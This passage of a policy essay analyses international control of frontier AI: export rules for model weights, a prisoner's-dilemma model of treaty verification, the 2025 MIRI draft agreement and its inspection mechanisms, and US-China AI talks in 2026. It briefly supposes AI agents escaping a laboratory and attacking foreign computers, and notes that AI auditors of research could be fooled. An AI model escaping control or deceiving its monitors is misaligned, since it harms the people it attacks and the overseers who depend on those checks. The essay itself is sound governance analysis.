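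Another version would forbid American companies to use Chinese models. Large companies would obey, and the law might protect users from hidden flaws in a foreign model, but it would do little against misuse because a criminal who had saved a copy would ignore it. If the president imposed the ban under emergency economic powers instead of a new statute, it could be challenged under an exception that Congress made for "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court has clearly decided whether model weights qualify.

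The government could also order American websites to stop hosting the files and cloud companies to stop running them. This would deter casual users and make the model harder for others to use, but copies would remain elsewhere. Removing copies could still be worthwhile for a small model that makes sexual images of children, because each removal prevents some harm. It would not keep a capable cyber model from a foreign intelligence service.

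These differences come from how many people a government has to watch. Chips are easier to watch than ideas, but the bureau has traditionally read the law to mean that a foreign laboratory renting chips over the internet has not received an export, which leaves a large gap. A government can also control unpublished weights while only a handful of companies hold them, if those companies can stop thieves from copying the files. It can control hosted access because the developer can refuse a request or close an account, as Anthropic did for everyone in June.

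Publishing a paper or a model's weights ends that control. Khawam similarly concludes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at other chokepoints. Chips are one such chokepoint, but many companies outside the United States and China already have enough of them to run a model as large as K3.

Timing therefore matters more than the severity of the law. If Anthropic had posted the weights of Mythos 5 on June 11, Lutnick could not have recalled any copies with his letter of June 12, and the company would have had a good argument that the letter no longer applied because the law excludes published information. A government that wants a say over the release of a model's weights has to act before the developer posts them, and it can reach only developers within its own borders unless other governments agree to do the same.

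## What states could agree, and how they could check it

Governments that want limits on AI to hold beyond their own borders need an agreement with other governments. The main parties would have to be the United States and China, where most frontier developers work. Each might prefer a joint halt to a race but keep racing for fear that the other would sign and then continue in secret.

### Why each side needs to check the other

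Suppose two states have agreed not to build a dangerous system. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, in invented units. The other state's values are the same, with the roles reversed.

| | Other state complies | Other state cheats |
|---|---:|---:|
| State complies | 10 | 0 |
| State cheats | 14 | 4 |

Without inspections, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 14 instead of 10 if the other state complies, and 4 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both states therefore cheat and get 4 each, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both complied. Promises alone do not solve this problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

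Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other state to resume its own work. Both then race and get 4. Cheating on a state that complies is worth 14 − 10*d* on average, so complying is better if *d* is above 0.4. Complying while the other state cheats is also less costly than before, since it is worth 4*d* instead of 0. A state does best to comply whenever it thinks the chance that the other will comply is higher than

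2(1 − *d*) / 3*d*.

To keep an agreement when inspectors catch half of all cheating, each state must be at least 67% confident that the other won't cheat. The threshold falls to 29% if inspectors catch 70%, and to about 7% if they catch 90%. With good inspections, states that barely trust each other can keep an agreement, but two states that are each sure the other will cheat will still race.

The result depends heavily on what a state would gain by winning in secret. If that were worth 40 instead of the 14 in the table, inspectors would have to catch more than 83% of cheats. A state that expects the system to destroy its maker along with everyone else would value winning at less than 10 and have no reason to cheat. Disagreement about whether a treaty is possible is therefore often about what the technology would do for its owner.

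### The draft agreement of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want worldwide membership. Members could buy AI chips from one another, and non-members would normally get none.

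The agreement would limit chips and research. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors watch continuously. Sixteen H100s at half their rated speed would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with an unmonitored group of that size would therefore struggle to train a forbidden model but could probably run a very capable one, since sixteen slightly newer chips are enough to run Kimi K3.

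Limits on chips would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold could produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper threshold today. This may overstate the danger from small runs, because Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gain appears only at large scale. But a single invention can also cause a sudden jump. The Transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of progress, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues cite.

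Article VIII of the draft restricts research only if it would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check. This includes training methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the computation they need. It also includes ways of spreading a training run over computers outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. Work on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, is not restricted.

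A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision, and could revise the boundaries as the field changed. Member states could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing it. Members would first use sanctions against countries that persisted, then other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or an attack.

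Scher and colleagues concede that governments currently lack the political will for this. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control has usually done.

### How inspectors could look for forbidden research

In June 2026, Scher listed 28 mechanisms that could help enforce the research limits. He considered three possible violators: a secret government project with excellent security, an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek that generally obeys the law, and a rogue academic with little money. Inspectors know where to find the company, and the academic would probably make slow progress. The government project is the hardest to deal with because inspectors may not know it exists.

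| Purpose | Number of mechanisms | Example | Precedent |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Inspecting any site at short notice | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Watching organizations that have declared themselves | 12 | Full-time auditors | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Cameras and seals at nuclear sites, a partial parallel |
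| Keeping models and methods from spreading | 3 | Keeping existing methods secret | US law on nuclear weapons design |

Scher considers whistleblowers and spies the most promising ways to find secret projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers and give their families asylum. The US securities regulator already gives people who report fraud between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other with its own intelligence tools and forbade interference with those tools.

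The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Inspectors can interview staff, and member states can demand an inspection anywhere, which the host cannot refuse. No state has ever used that right. The convention is good evidence that governments will accept intrusive inspections, but it provides little evidence that these inspections catch violators.

Companies that had declared themselves would have auditors in their offices, as every American nuclear power plant has had resident inspectors since 1978. An AI system could also read all of a company's code and report only likely violations, which would protect trade secrets better than a foreign inspector would. Somebody would have to check that the system read everything and that nobody had fooled it.

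Reviewing training runs could expose a secret research project. Suppose a hidden group discovers a better training method using a few chips. To get the full benefit, it needs a large data centre, and inspectors monitor all the large ones they know of. They check whether each run uses only methods known before the agreement, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The review cannot detect a project that has a large data centre the inspectors don't know about. The closest working model is probably the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to Scher and colleagues.

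The remaining mechanisms serve more to prevent violations than to verify compliance. American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default since 1946, and governments could protect AI methods similarly. A gentler precedent from nuclear policy is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work.

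The nuclear comparison is weakest on the most important point, detection. Chips are the only part of AI research with much of a physical footprint, and many discoveries need very few of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. Scher considers secret data centres the most serious challenge to the scheme.

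AI systems that do research would make secret projects harder to detect. A secret project now needs rare experts, any of whom might talk. Once AI can do the work, the project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. AI agents already do a large share of the work at OpenAI, so whistleblowers may soon be much less useful. But inspectors could monitor AI systems doing research far more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and moral objections.

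A ban could still greatly reduce research even if some people evaded it. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because investors would leave and most people obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, four years of erosion in the chip limits would instead take at least forty. He calls the estimate speculative, and it would be too optimistic if a few criminals could each direct thousands of AI agents.

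Treaties have sometimes excluded activities that governments could not check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed nuclear tests underground, where they were hard to detect. An AI agreement might likewise begin by covering large training runs but not small experiments.

### Objections and replies

Banning research on a subject seriously restricts free inquiry, and banning anyone from teaching or publishing it is worse. In the United States, such a ban would also face constitutional objections, which are stronger for papers than for model weights. No court has settled whether the government may treat privately discovered nuclear information as secret from the start, because the government dropped its case against the magazine *The Progressive*.

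Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a long halt would fail without such restrictions. Their argument is sound for a halt of decades, but much weaker for the extra year or two that Amodei wants for work on alignment. Two years of research would erode the chip limits by a factor of about nine, and governments could set the limits lower to compensate. A short pause therefore probably doesn't need most of the research ban.

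Researchers would also lose some privacy. Scher's list includes monitoring software on their computers, workplaces where they may not bring their own devices, and lie detectors, which he admits are unreliable. Suppose that 30 of 30,000 researchers work on a secret project, and that a lie detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Testing everyone would flag 24 guilty people and about 3,000 innocent ones. Scher would use such a result only as a reason to look further, but an investigation can ruin an innocent person's career.

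He replies that some of the best measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, hardly intrude on anyone, and that automated checks could keep people from seeing most of the data. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, and inspectors would have to watch more of them as the research became cheaper.

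The term "capabilities research", meaning work that makes AI systems more capable, is unclear in borderline cases. Officials would have to decide whether near-miss training, the invented method that halves a laboratory's training bill, reduces the cost "dramatically". A hospital could use the method to train a model that only reads X-rays, which the draft allows, but readers of its paper could learn how to train a general-purpose model more cheaply. Safety research is also hard to classify, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

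Under the draft, researchers could ask the Research Controls division for a ruling, and Scher suggests that they register their plans in advance to avoid breaking the rules by accident. He leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. Clear categories would be fairer to scientists and would help states trust each other, because under vague ones a government accused of cheating could always reply that the work was permitted. A numerical limit, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, is much harder to dispute.

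Governments could also abuse these powers. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Officials could question a dissident physicist about AI every week, or use inspections to collect a foreign company's secrets. The draft offers some protection by letting a researcher's home state oversee interviews, but this does not protect researchers from their own government.

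Scher and colleagues answer that building superintelligence would be more dangerous to freedom, because one to ten people might control it. They add that narrow powers, transparency and shared control between countries would make abuse less likely. Their argument is less convincing if superintelligence is decades away, because the agreement would create surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

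A state that cheats successfully would gain more under an agreement than in an open race, because its honest rivals would have stopped. Reviewing training runs reduces this advantage by keeping that state from using its discoveries in monitored data centres. The advantage grows again if new methods need few chips.

A state could also openly withdraw from the agreement and restart its data centres. If the world's AI chips and the factories that make them had been dismantled, rebuilding could take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling them because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, so under their draft other states might have little time to respond to a withdrawal.

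### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

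After a summit in Washington that September, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other.

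US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military actions without human involvement. Neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

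None of this limits model training or research into better methods, or provides for inspections of laboratories. The promise about nuclear weapons was relatively easy to make, because neither government has much to gain by secretly letting a machine decide to launch them. The incentive to seek a secret lead in AI is far stronger. Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement but said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

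The talks could still be useful. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a phone call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Shared tests would also be a practical first step towards limits, because two governments cannot enforce a limit on what models can do until they agree on how to measure those abilities.

### What one state can promise alone

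A state can try to make its own promises believable even without an agreement. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it had the means. They call this "restraint", but it limits only how a state uses AI, and the state could still develop it. They want to prevent a war in which a frightened rival attacks before the United States gains an overwhelming advantage.

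A government can make a promise more credible by ensuring that it would lose something by breaking it. Announcing the promise publicly, for instance, puts its reputation at risk. Patell and Guest see two reasons why this may not be enough. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Leaders can also be replaced, or change their minds once they have the power, so a rival that trusts the current president may fear the next one. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

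The alternative is to make the threatening act difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. This would be more convincing than putting a reputation at stake, but some of the mechanisms they discuss depend on technology that does not exist yet.

They are more hopeful about an uncertain rival. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to destroy a rival. The combined risk is 10%. If reassurance cuts the 40% to 20%, the combined risk falls to 5%, which may be low enough to make a preventive war look foolish. The promise can therefore be worth making even if the rival does not fully believe it.

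Stopping a large training run is easier to demonstrate than good intentions. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's six-week delay was a real pause, but under the 2025 draft, operators would switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors would confirm that they stay off. A government could offer this for one large data centre before any treaty exists. It would lose the use of the chips, and its rivals could check that they were off, though they still would not know whether research continued on smaller machines.
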